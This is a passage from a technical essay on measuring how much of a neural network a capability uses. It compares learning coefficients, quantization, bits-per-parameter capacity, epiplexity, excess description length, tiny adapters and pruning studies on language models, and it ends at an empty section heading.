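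Multiplying by d gives a total of λ log₂(1/ε) bits. For the four-weight network, with ε = 2⁻¹⁰, the result is:

| | LLC | Bits per weight | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability A | 1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Capability B | 1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| A and B together | 3/2 | 3.75 | 15 |

For A, w₁ and w₂ must lie within about √ε = 1/32 of their correct values, which takes 5 bits each. The separate totals for A and B sum to 20 bits, but the joint total is 15 bits because both capabilities use w₂, so its 5 bits are counted only once.

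The figure of 2.5 bits per weight is an average of 5, 5, 0 and 0. Ordinary quantization rounds all weights to the same grid, so it can't use more bits for some weights than for others. At 2.5 bits the spacing is about 0.18, far too coarse for w₁ unless the grid happens to include the value 1. To guarantee the required accuracy, a uniform grid needs about 5 bits for every weight, including those that have no effect, or about 20 bits in total, whether for A, B or both together. The volume comparison therefore gives a necessary condition, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that rounding will be harmless.

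In a quadratic landscape, if the rounding errors are independent, rounding weights to a grid with spacing h raises the loss by an average of about h²/24 times the trace of the Hessian. Doubling the curvature in every direction has the same effect as doubling the number of directions. Uniform quantization therefore measures something close to total curvature, which the LLC is designed not to depend on.

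### Quantizing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues compared the two quantities in Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded all weights to evenly spaced values between −m and m, moved any weight outside that range to its nearest end, and chose m to minimize the loss. They looked for the smallest number of intervals between these values at which the loss rose by no more than 0.5. A model that needs more intervals is less compressible. They chose 0.5 because the loss began to climb steeply around there, and other tolerances gave similar curves.

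They estimated the LLC of the same checkpoints with preconditioned SGLD. For each model, the critical number of intervals rose linearly with the LLC over a large part of training, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit).

Urdshals and colleagues used only checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000 in their fits, because the original training runs appeared unstable later. For two of the small models, they also dropped the checkpoint at step 90,000 because their quantization method failed there. Some of the remaining points appear in the graphs but not in the fits, and the researchers give no rule for choosing which. The R² of 0.98 is less impressive because the excluded points could have lowered it.

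Another problem is that both quantities generally rose during training, and any two quantities that rise smoothly together will correlate strongly. The critical number of intervals, plotted against the training step, gave curves much like those for the LLC. But an LLC curve can be smooth and still misleading, like the one Ji and colleagues obtained for Pythia-1B. A stronger test would compare networks at the same stage of training and with the same loss but different LLCs.

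The formula also predicts that the number of intervals should grow exponentially with the LLC, not in a straight line, because the number of bits is proportional to the LLC and the number of intervals is 2 to the power of the number of bits. The two are hard to tell apart over a narrow range, but the predicted number of bits is far too low. With ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, and the formula gives λ/d bits per weight. The estimated LLCs were in the hundreds, so the largest model should need less than a millionth of a bit per weight. According to Qiu and colleagues, the best practical methods need up to 4 bits per weight to keep the loss nearly unchanged. Urdshals and colleagues themselves describe LLC estimates in the hundreds as unrealistic for networks of this size. Their experiment supports using the estimates to order the checkpoints of one model, but not to calculate how many bits a model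 contains.

The relationship between LLC and compressibility was looser for other kinds of compression. When weight matrices were replaced with products of smaller ones, models with higher LLCs were mostly harder to compress, but the trend flattened for the 6.9-billion-parameter model late in training. Adding noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected result, but adding the same amount to all weights gave a more complicated one. After random attention heads were removed and the models were retrained, the loss curves were too ragged to compare.

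All these experiments measured loss on the Pile, a general collection of text. Urdshals and colleagues note that much of a model's capacity goes to memorized text that may be irrelevant to a particular capability, so a capability could survive far stronger compression than the model as a whole. One could test this by repeating the search with a loss that measures only one capability.

### How many bits can a network hold?

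To express a capability's bits as a share of the network's capacity, we need a total. One candidate is the figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter from the first section.

Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training small transformers on datasets of many sizes, made up of sequences of 64 random tokens. The vocabulary had 2,048 tokens, so each sequence contained 704 bits. They counted how many bits each network saved in encoding its data and took the maximum. This is a lower limit on the true capacity, because training may not find the best weights. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits held no data.

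A year earlier, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had found that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. They trained models on English biographies of invented people with random birthdays, birth cities, universities, majors and employers, then calculated the minimum number of bits needed to store the facts as accurately as each model did. Reaching 2 bits per parameter required about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and 100 exposures gave only 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not lower the figure, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

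Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn English sentence patterns and how to find a fact from a person's name, and they saw each fact a limited number of times. These differences may explain part of the gap between 3.6 and 2, but not all of it. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) replaced English sentences with bare facts such as (Paris, capital of, France), drew the answers at random, and trained for up to 40,000 exposures. They still found only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their six largest datasets.

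Basareh and colleagues required perfect recall, whereas Morris and colleagues counted some bits even when a network only narrowed down the next token. Basareh and colleagues' networks also had to predict only one token per fact, while those of Morris and colleagues predicted every token in a sequence. Either difference could matter. Depth is a less likely explanation, since Basareh and colleagues used one-layer networks for these measurements, and the one-layer networks of Morris and colleagues held between 2.9 and 3.9 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision.

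Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted Morris and colleagues' definition to small two-layer transformers that learned one random label for each short input. They found only 0.785 bits per parameter, so it is hard to treat any of the figures as a constant of transformers in general.

| Source | What the network held | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | random sequences, partly or fully memorized | about 3.6 |
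| Allen-Zhu and Li | facts in English biographies, 1,000 exposures | about 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | the same, 100 exposures | about 1 |
| Basareh and colleagues | bare random facts, all recalled | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Song and Ye | one random label per short input | 0.785 |
| Qiu and colleagues | what a model learned from ordinary training data | about 1 |

The last row estimates how much information training actually put into a language model, while the other rows estimate how much a network could hold. For a model with a billion parameters, a capability that takes up 10 million bits would be 1 percent of the last row's total and about 0.3 percent of the capacity that Morris and colleagues' figure implies.

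The number of bits per weight also depends on which parameters one counts. Basareh and colleagues' largest dataset had 49,920 facts with about 14 bits each, or about 700,000 bits in all. The smallest network that learned them had 4,617 weights outside its embedding table, the list of vectors that represent the entities and relations. Dividing by only those weights gives about 150 bits per weight, several times more than a weight can physically store. The embedding table contained 99 percent of the parameters, and including it lowers the figure to about 2.2.

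Finally, the total depends on training. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk text. At 100 exposures, the models stored one-twentieth as much of the useful information as they did without the junk. When a special marker was placed in front of the useful text, they stored half as much as without the junk. Basareh and colleagues found that networks needed fewer weights when the facts followed a pattern, such as relations that hold in both directions. But this saving disappeared when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, so a pattern in the data lowers the number of bits a network uses only if training leads the network to use that pattern.

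### Structure and randomness for a limited observer

None of these totals separates a useful pattern from a random string that a network has memorized. Finzi and colleagues proposed epiplexity as a measure of the structure in a dataset that an observer with limited computing power can learn. Among all programs that finish within a time limit T, one looks for the program P* that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

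where |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the expected number of bits needed to encode the dataset X with the program's probabilities. The length of P* is the epiplexity, and the remaining cost of the data is the time-bounded entropy.

Random bits have low epiplexity because the best program gives every string the same probability. Almost all of their description length is entropy. A string that repeats 01 has little of either. Data between these extremes can contain both structure and randomness.

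The time limit matters for data such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator, a short program whose output no efficient algorithm can tell apart from random bits. An observer with unlimited time could find the program and its starting value and describe the output in a few bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer with limited time, the same output has almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity.

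They demonstrated the difference with cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off and change according to a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, using three rules of about equal length, so rule length alone would not have predicted how much the models learned. With rule 15, which produces regular patterns, the models learned the task quickly, and both entropy and epiplexity were low. With rule 30, which produces chaotic patterns, the loss never fell, so entropy was high and epiplexity was low. With rule 54, the loss kept falling during training, and epiplexity was high.

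The order of the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position, or as the final position followed by the moves. Inferring the moves from the position is harder than working out the position from the moves. With enough computing power, the harder order gave higher entropy and higher epiplexity, although the games were the same. The number of bits needed to describe a capability can therefore depend on which part of the data comes first.

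To estimate epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues use the area above the final loss or the requential code, and search for the model size and amount of training that give the shortest total code length for each compute budget. The result describes a dataset and a budget, not a particular trained network. For a single capability, one would use a version that counts only the information needed to predict the outputs from the inputs. This is closer to the capacity the capability needs than to the capacity it occupies, because the search rules out models that use more bits than necessary. However, it doesn't require the model to reach a fixed score.

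### When a list costs as much as a rule

Addition modulo 23 has 529 possible sums, and each answer takes 4.52 bits. Suppose a model that computes the sums by rule takes 1,000 bits to describe. A list of 221 answers also takes about 1,000 bits, but the rule gives all 529. With fewer than 221 examples, the list is shorter than the rule, so Marty and colleagues call memorization the rational solution when data are scarce.

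Epiplexity distinguishes memorized answers from a rule only in some cases. If each random answer appears once in the data, writing it into the program saves nothing, so it counts as entropy. If the same list of answers appears thousands of times, the best program includes it, just as it would include a rule. For example, a reader can't derive the dates of battles from one another, but the dates recur throughout the training text, so 1,000 bits of them add as much epiplexity as a 1,000-bit rule.

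Song and Ye's experiments suggest that rules and lists can also take up similar amounts of room in real networks. They trained transformers on half of all division problems modulo a prime. For the prime 113, the training set has 6,328 problems, whose answers would take about 43,000 bits to memorize if they followed no rule. At 0.785 bits per parameter, that takes about 55,000 parameters. The smallest networks that solved the training problems and the unseen ones were only slightly smaller. A short computer program can do the same divisions, so the rule takes up much more room in these transformers than in a programming language.

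A larger version of the task can distinguish the two. Doubling the prime roughly quadruples the number of problems, and a list grows with it, while the program for the rule stays almost the same length. The LLC estimates for modular addition showed a similar contrast between networks that had learned the rule and networks that had memorized random tables. A single measurement in bits would not have shown this difference.

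## How much information must be added to bring a capability out?

The description lengths in the previous section start from an untrained network, so they count everything that training puts into the weights. Someone who already has a trained model needs to add only the information it lacks for the task. The two main measures of this added information, in bits, are conditional task complexity and excess description length.

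### Task complexity with and without a model

Vergara-Browne and colleagues write C(T_δ) for the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on a task T. They write C(T_δ | θ) for the length of the shortest program that does so when it can also read the weights θ of a given model. The difference is the information that the model contains about the task:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

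Suppose a program needs a billion bits to solve 90 percent of grade-school word problems, because it has to handle English as well as arithmetic. If a program that can use a language model needs only 5,000 bits to reach the same score, then the model contains almost a billion bits of information about the task at that score.

A program doesn't have to use the model's weights, so C(T_δ | θ) is at most C(T_δ). A program can also include the weights, so C(T_δ) is at most C(T_δ | θ) plus the length of the shortest description of the weights, up to a constant. A model therefore can't contain much more information about a task than it takes to describe the model.

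No algorithm can compute these shortest lengths in general, but the length of any program that reaches the score is an upper limit. The length also depends on the programming language, though switching languages changes it by at most a constant that is the same for every task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use Python and don't count the code in its libraries.

They developed the measure to make sense of the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it how to present its answers. In their version, the hypothesis holds for a model if many useful tasks are complex without the model but simple with it.

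### Three kinds of short program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues built their programs in three ways:

1. Compressed training data. The program contains some examples, decompresses them with the model's help, and trains the model on them. The current model's probabilities compress each batch just before the model trains on it, as in prequential coding.
2. Adapters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, but its smallest adapter has only 8,192. The program contains the adapter's entries, usually at 16 bits each.
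3. Compressed prompts. The program contains a text with a few worked examples, and sometimes an explanation of the task, and puts it in front of every question. The weights don't change.

Prompts gave the best results for the shortest programs, training data for medium-length ones, and adapters for the longest. A 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3-7B's score on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, from 22.6 to 34.4. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as avoiding commas, all the models reached their best score with slightly more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

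The shortest programs consist mostly of ordinary code. The Python script takes 3,704 bits for a prompt program and 2,832 bits for one that trains on data. A script that only runs the unmodified model takes 2,952 bits. The 4,358-bit program that raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2 percent on grade-school mathematics therefore contains at most about 1,530 bits about the task, or about 650 if it is a prompt program. For programs this short, the choice of language and libraries affects the length more than the task does.

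### Before and after post-training

Developers usually follow pretraining with post-training, which uses instructions, model answers and feedback to make a model more useful. Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated their measurements at each stage. Their best program for Olmo3-7B scored 1.1 percent on grade-school mathematics when it started from random weights and 67.6 percent when it started from pretrained weights, but the second program was about 5 million bits long. For the post-trained model, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. On IFEval, the pretrained model needed about 25 million bits to reach its best score, while program length hardly affected the post-trained model's score.

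Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training bringing out what the models had learned in pretraining. However, the post-training data included material from the training sets of both tests, which they acknowledge could explain part of the effect. Post-training may have moved the missing 5 million bits from the program into the weights. The data was easily large enough to supply them, since 5 million bits is about 0.6 megabytes and the post-training data for the Olmo3 models was about 180 gigabytes.

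Some of the upper limits are also very loose. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, reached its best pretrained score on grade-school mathematics only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of a full set of fine-tuned weights. But a program could produce the same weights by containing the training data, which take only about 30 million bits, and repeating the fine-tuning. It would be more than a thousand times shorter. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make a similar argument against earlier work that compressed the changes from fine-tuning to one bit per weight, which for this model would still be 3 billion bits.

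### An easily reached capability can be any size

A capability that takes little added information to bring out isn't necessarily small. When post-training reduced the program for Olmo3-7B from millions of bits to thousands, the computation that solves the word problems presumably didn't become hundreds of times smaller, and the model just needed less added information to run it.

The information I(T_δ; θ) would be closer to a measure of size, but nobody has a good estimate of C(T_δ). Writing the whole model into the program gives an upper limit, which is about 512 billion bits for Olmo3-32B at 16 bits per weight. A smaller network that could do the task would lower this limit, but subtracting one upper limit from another doesn't bound the difference in either direction. The experiments are therefore consistent with the model containing anywhere from very little information about grade-school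 mathematics to hundreds of billions of bits.

Even an exact value of I(T_δ; θ) would not measure the occupied capacity, because I(T_δ; θ) can never exceed C(T_δ), the information the task needs, however inefficiently the network performs it. For example, if a 500-bit program can sort a list of numbers, then by this definition no model contains more than 500 bits about sorting, even though a language model might use millions of weights to sort.

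### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues measure the added cost from the training process instead of searching for a short program. They fine-tune a model with initial weights θ₀ on n examples and define the excess description length, or EDL, as

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L_test(θ*) is the final model's average loss on new examples. The sum is the length of the prequential message. It covers only the first pass through the data, although training may continue for several more passes. EDL is the area above the final loss from the previous section, where the final loss is measured on new examples and training starts from a pretrained model.

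EDL is not an upper bound on the conditional complexity, because it isn't the length of a program that anyone could run. A program that trains on compressed data has to contain the inputs as well as the labels, including the unpredictable part of the labels that EDL subtracts. EDL also depends on the training procedure. If a low learning rate makes the loss fall more slowly, EDL rises, even if the final model is equally good.

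For the 1,000 random labels in the previous section, EDL is zero as long as the final model still gives all ten classes the same probability on new examples.

A network that has memorized random labels may instead become overconfident. If its test loss rises to 5 bits per label while the message still takes about 3,322 bits, EDL is 3,322 − 5,000 = −1,678 bits. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL can't be negative on average, but only for training that never increases the expected loss on new data. In practice, this means stopping before the model overfits. With this precaution, shuffling the labels is a useful control. When they tried it, EDL fell to nearly zero.

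EDL is harder to interpret when the structure appears only in rare inputs. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are chemistry questions, and learning a rule lowers the loss on each of them from 4 bits to 1. The average loss over all inputs then falls by only 0.03 bits. In general, a rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of the inputs lowers the expected loss by πΔ bits per example.

If the model learns the rule after 20 chemistry questions, each of those questions takes 3 more bits than it would under the final model, or 60 extra bits in total. That is 0.006 bits per example in a training set of 10,000 mixed examples, 100 of which are about chemistry, but 0.6 bits per example in a training set of only 100 chemistry questions. The model learns the same rule in both cases, so a low EDL per example can hide a large improvement on a narrow set of inputs.

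The training and test examples must also come from the same distribution. Suppose the model trains on the 100 chemistry questions but the test uses the full mixture, where other inputs have a loss of 2 bits. The message takes 20 × 4 + 80 × 1 = 160 bits and the average test loss is 1.99 bits, so EDL is 160 − 100 × 1.99 = −39 bits, even though the model has learned the rule. An evaluator interested in chemistry should therefore train and test on chemistry.

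Finally, EDL is based on loss, while a capability depends on reaching a score, and loss can improve while the score stays flat or falls. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on just 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, although their loss on held-out data improved. A smaller model could therefore have a positive EDL because it absorbed information about how the solutions are written, without solving more problems.

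### Eliciting and teaching

Donoway and colleagues want to use EDL to distinguish eliciting a capability from teaching one. Suppose a model can apply eight rules and assigns each an equal probability of being the one a task requires. On one question, only one of the rules gives the answer "yes", so the model gives "yes" a probability of 1/8. If the correct answer is "yes", encoding that label takes 3 bits, and the label identifies the rule the task requires. The model can then answer every later question correctly, so its total EDL is 3 bits.

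A yes-or-no label provides at most 1 bit on average. The average here is about 0.54 bits, because "no" was much more likely and would have ruled out only one of the eight rules. But a single lucky example can provide more than 1 bit, which helps explain how a few examples can sometimes bring out a broad capability.

Teaching takes more information because the model has to learn the parts of the capability as well as when to use them. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with a task made up of K separate concepts. Each example shows one concept at random, and seeing a concept once lowers the loss on it by Δ bits from then on. The expected EDL after n examples is approximately

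EDL = KΔ [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

With 100 concepts and Δ = 3 bits, this gives the following comparison with the eight-rule example:

| Training examples | Teaching, total bits | Teaching, bits per example | Eliciting, total bits | Eliciting, bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 79 | 0.79 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 179 | 160 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.003 |

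EDL per example rises at first when a model is being taught, but falls from the start in elicitation. In teaching, the model still fails on about nine tenths of the concepts after ten examples, so its final loss is nearly as high as its initial loss and there is little area between them. EDL per example peaks at about 1.79 examples per concept, then falls because new examples mostly repeat concepts the model has already seen.

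A falling curve therefore does not prove elicitation, since even the smallest training set in an experiment may lie beyond the peak. The model also learns the answer format, such as the phrase "The answer is", within a few examples. This can make EDL per example fall early even if the model has yet to learn the skill. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

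The two patterns appear in experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and the 1-billion-parameter TinyStories-1B. *Bits That Count* finds distinct patterns on reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following as well. The best evidence comes from an intervention in which the researchers first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign. The pattern on the target task then changed from teaching to eliciting, and the information required fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. This evidence is stronger because the researchers knew what the model had already learned, which they could only infer from the curve with an ordinary pretrained model.

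Donoway and colleagues also divide EDL by the number of trainable parameters to find when a small adapter starts to do worse than full fine-tuning. Adapters started to do worse at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation, but only above about 1 bit per parameter in teaching. The elicitation figure may be lower just because a model that already has the capability has little left to absorb. It can't be a storage limit, since similar adapters absorbed at least ten times as much per parameter during teaching. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis for these thresholds is still an open question.

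Measurements with random data suggest that weights can store more than either threshold. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) finds that full fine-tuning can store 3.95 bits per parameter in an already trained model, close to the 3.6 bits that earlier experiments found for models trained from scratch.

### Adapting a model with very few parameters

Before researchers measured the added cost in bits, they counted parameters. Chunyuan Li and colleagues introduced the method in 2018 under the name of intrinsic dimension. They trained a short list of numbers v instead of the weights themselves, and used a fixed random matrix P to turn the list into a change in all the weights:

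w = w₀ + Pv

The intrinsic dimension is the smallest length of v that gives a chosen fraction of full performance, usually 90 percent. Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues applied the idea to fine-tuning in 2020 and got the figure of 200 parameters for RoBERTa cited in the first section.

The four-weight network shows that the intrinsic dimension depends on the starting weights, and that using random directions can make it larger than the number of weights that must change. Capability A requires w₁ and w₂ to be 1. From (0, 0, 0, 0), two random directions are enough to reach A, but one almost never is, so the intrinsic dimension is 2, the same as the number of weights A occupies. From (1, 1, 0, 0), which already has A, the intrinsic dimension is 0, although A still occupies two weights. From (0, 1, 1, 0), only w₁ has to change, but a single random direction would almost always change w₂ too, so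 the intrinsic dimension is again 2.

Experiments on small networks often find a clear threshold in the number of dimensions needed for training to succeed. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) fine-tuned a very small language model, bert-tiny, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and training went from failure to success as the number of dimensions increased over a narrow range. An image classifier in the same paper needed more dimensions for 100 classes than for ten, although the number of parameters was nearly the same. The paper warns against generalizing from bert-tiny to large language models.

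Performance seems to improve more gradually in larger models. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that it took training thousands of randomly chosen parameters or more to recover nearly all of the gap to full fine-tuning. The recovered share follows an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grows. The same kind of curve fits several task formats, model families and model sizes, including reasoning models. The parameter counts are upper limits on the number needed, since carefully chosen parameters might do better than random ones.

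Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, needed even fewer. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V describe the few directions along which W acts most strongly (two in the main experiments), the Pᵢ are fixed random matrices, and only the numbers vᵢ change during training. Many weight matrices can share the same numbers, so the whole update can be as small as one parameter.

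Training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on grade-school mathematics from 76 to 91 percent, and training 120 parameters raised it to 95 percent. In this method, the model tries several answers to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. At 16 bits each, 13 parameters take up 208 bits. The adapter script that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used takes up 8,376 bits, so the code needed to apply such an update can be about 40 times as long as the update itself.

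The 15-point gain may be smaller than it looks. The same paper also reports a score of 88.2 percent for the unmodified model on this test, a figure from another research group. From that baseline, the 13 parameters add only about 3 or 4 percentage points. A model's score can depend on the prompt and on how the evaluator extracts its answers, so part of the gain may come from adapting to the format of the test.

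The results on a wider set of tests are more convincing. When Morris and colleagues trained on harder problems and averaged over six mathematics tests, the unmodified model scored 40.3 percent, and full fine-tuning raised the score to 55.2 percent. Training 13 parameters raised it to 50.1 percent, about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 parameters raised it to 53.2 percent, 87 percent of the gain. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

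The training method made a large difference. With supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, the same model reached only 83 percent on the grade-school problems with 13 parameters and 84 percent with 120. Morris and colleagues attribute this difference to the information in the training signal. A worked solution contains many details of wording that don't affect whether the answer is right, and supervised training teaches the model to reproduce them all. In reinforcement learning, the useful signal is whether each answer is correct, which is at most 1 bit per attempt. With 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes through the data, the total is at most 90,000 bits.

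They conclude that reinforcement learning makes updates that contain more useful information for their size, but 13 numbers of 16 bits each allow the same 2²⁰⁸ possible updates with either method. Reinforcement learning found a better update because it optimized for correct answers rather than for imitating a text. The score after supervised training is therefore a poor guide to how much information the model needed, and a better search might find an even smaller update that works.

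A parameter count also leaves out precision. Morris and colleagues found that, for the same total number of bits, fewer parameters at 32 bits worked better than more parameters at 16 bits. An update with fewer parameters can therefore contain as much information as one with more, so results from different studies are easier to compare in bits.

The amount of information that had to be added also varied between model families. Qwen2.5 models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama 3 models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have contained problems similar to those in the test. If so, a tiny update could work partly by bringing out remembered solutions. They tested only mathematics, so it is unclear whether such small updates would work for other capabilities.

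Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5 percent of the performance of full fine-tuning. We would expect the opposite if the size of the update reflected how much of the network is in use, because the updated model can still use all the original weights and a larger model has more of them.

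## How small a network can keep the capability?

Researchers can test how much of a network a capability needs by making the network smaller until it loses the capability. This is more direct than measuring the size of an update, which doesn't show how much of the network is needed. They can shrink the network by pruning it after training, or by distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate it.

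Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, use a simple form of pruning. They sort the weights into groups that belong together, such as a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. Each group g has an ablation score, which is the change in loss when they set its weights to zero:

s(g) = |L(w) − L(w with g set to zero)|

Here L is the average loss on inputs that use the capability. They delete the groups in order of score, lowest first. One can turn this into a measurement by choosing a required accuracy and recording the smallest network that still reaches it.

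In the four-weight network, the ablation scores for capability A are 1 for w₁ and w₂ and 0 for w₃ and w₄. Pruning deletes w₃ and w₄ and then stops, because removing either remaining weight would raise the loss from 0 to 1. This leaves two weights, the same as the number of pinned directions.

The two counts differ when a weight has to be zero. If the excess loss is w², the data determine w, so it adds 1/2 to the LLC, but pruning can delete it without raising the loss. The earlier network with ten spare neurons, whose correct output is always zero, had an LLC of 2. Pruning removes the whole network and gives a count of zero, which is the better answer for a network that has learned no capability.

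### Scoring the parts of a large network

Computing an ablation score takes a separate evaluation for each group, which is slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Michaud and colleagues therefore use a linear estimate for larger networks:

ŝ(g) = |Σ (∂L/∂wᵢ) · (−wᵢ)|, summed over the weights in g

One gradient calculation gives the estimate for every group. But all the gradients are zero at the four-weight network's minimum, so the estimate is zero even for the weights that A requires. A language model is rarely at an exact minimum on a narrow set of inputs, so its gradients contain some information. For Llama-3.2-1B on Python code, Michaud and colleagues found that the logarithms of the estimated and true scores correlated at 0.80 for neurons, but at only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

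Even exact scores can be misleading when two parts do the same job. In the earlier network whose output is a + b − ab, both weights have a score of zero, so pruning reaches them early. Once it removes one, the other becomes essential and pruning stops, possibly before reaching useless weights with slightly higher scores. Recomputing the scores after every deletion avoids this problem but takes much longer.

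The absolute value in the score is also a problem because some parts of a network make it perform worse. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) removed up to three attention heads from language models with about 3 billion parameters, without retraining. SmolLM3's accuracy rose from 70.4 to 83.5 percent on arithmetic problems they had not used to choose the heads. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and task they report, usually by one to three percentage points. Removing a harmful head changes the loss a lot, so a score based on the absolute change ranks the head as important and pruning keeps it. Pruning by a signed score would remove it first, and could produce a smaller network that does better than the original.

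Nguyen and colleagues also explain how successful training can produce a harmful head. Suppose an input U is either 1 or −1. In one task the correct answer ignores U, and in another it includes the term aU. A network that has to use the same coefficient on U in both tasks does best with a/2, which gives a squared error of a²/4 on each. Deleting U's contribution lowers the error to zero on the first task and raises it to a² on the second. They prove that training a simplified attention model can put this contribution in a single head, but they don't claim this happened in the language models.

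### Sufficient, exclusive and critical weights

Researchers who look for the weights behind a capability may be looking for different sets. For capability A in the four-weight network, these are:

| Set | Definition | Weights | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | the fewest weights that keep A when all others are zero | w₁ and w₂ | 2 |
| Exclusive | the weights that A uses and B doesn't | w₁ | 1 |
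| Critical | the fewest weights whose removal destroys A | w₁ or w₂ | 1 |

Only the sufficient set is itself a network that has the capability. Exclusive sets are useful for removing A without harming B, and critical sets are the easiest to find because testing them leaves the rest of the network intact.

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for critical sets of attention heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, which form about 9 trillion possible sets of five, far too many to test. So they switched off random groups of heads, measured the accuracy each time, and fitted a model in which each head changes accuracy by a fixed amount, which is zero for most heads. A hundred evaluations were enough to find five heads whose removal lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 48 percentage points. Searching for the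 heads one at a time took 5,120 evaluations and found a set whose removal lowered accuracy by 55 points.

The effect was strongest in Qwen2.5-7B, where removing five of the 784 heads cut the score on grade-school mathematics by about 60 points and the average score on four general tests by only 1 point. But when Bair and colleagues kept the critical heads and removed most of the others, the model did poorly. In Llama-3.1-8B, two heads accounted for most of the loss, and earlier research had found that one of them attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Without those numbers, the model can't do the sum, even if the addition happens elsewhere in the network.

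Some heads were critical for almost every task. Removing a single head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered the average mathematics score by 81 points, the average coding score by 63 and the general average by 38. Bair and colleagues excluded such heads from their lists because they wanted heads specific to one task, but a network that does mathematics also needs the shared heads.

They also conclude that capabilities are more localized in larger models, though their mathematics results are mixed. Removing five heads lowered the score by 23 points in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and by 41 points in the 3-billion and 8-billion versions. In the Qwen models, the drop was 32 points with 3 billion parameters, 60 with 7 billion and 23 with 14 billion.

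In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tried to find the exclusive set. They scored each weight by its absolute size times the typical strength of its input, once on mathematics problems and once on other text. For Llama-3.2-1B, they took the top 15 percent of weights in each layer for mathematics, then left out those that were also in the top 15 percent for the other text. This left between 1.5 and 1.8 percent of the model's weights. Setting these weights to zero destroyed the model's ability to solve grade-school math problems, while its scores on reading comprehension and general knowledge fell about as much as when the researchers deleted the same number of weights at random.

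When they instead deleted all the top-scoring weights for mathematics, the other abilities collapsed too. By their figures, more than four fifths of those weights also scored high on the other text. A sufficient set for mathematics is therefore probably much larger than the exclusive set. The size of the exclusive set also depends on the cutoff. A weight just inside the top 15 percent for mathematics and just outside it for other text counts as exclusive, even though its two scores are nearly the same. With a cutoff of 100 percent, no weight would count as exclusive.

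### Training a smaller student

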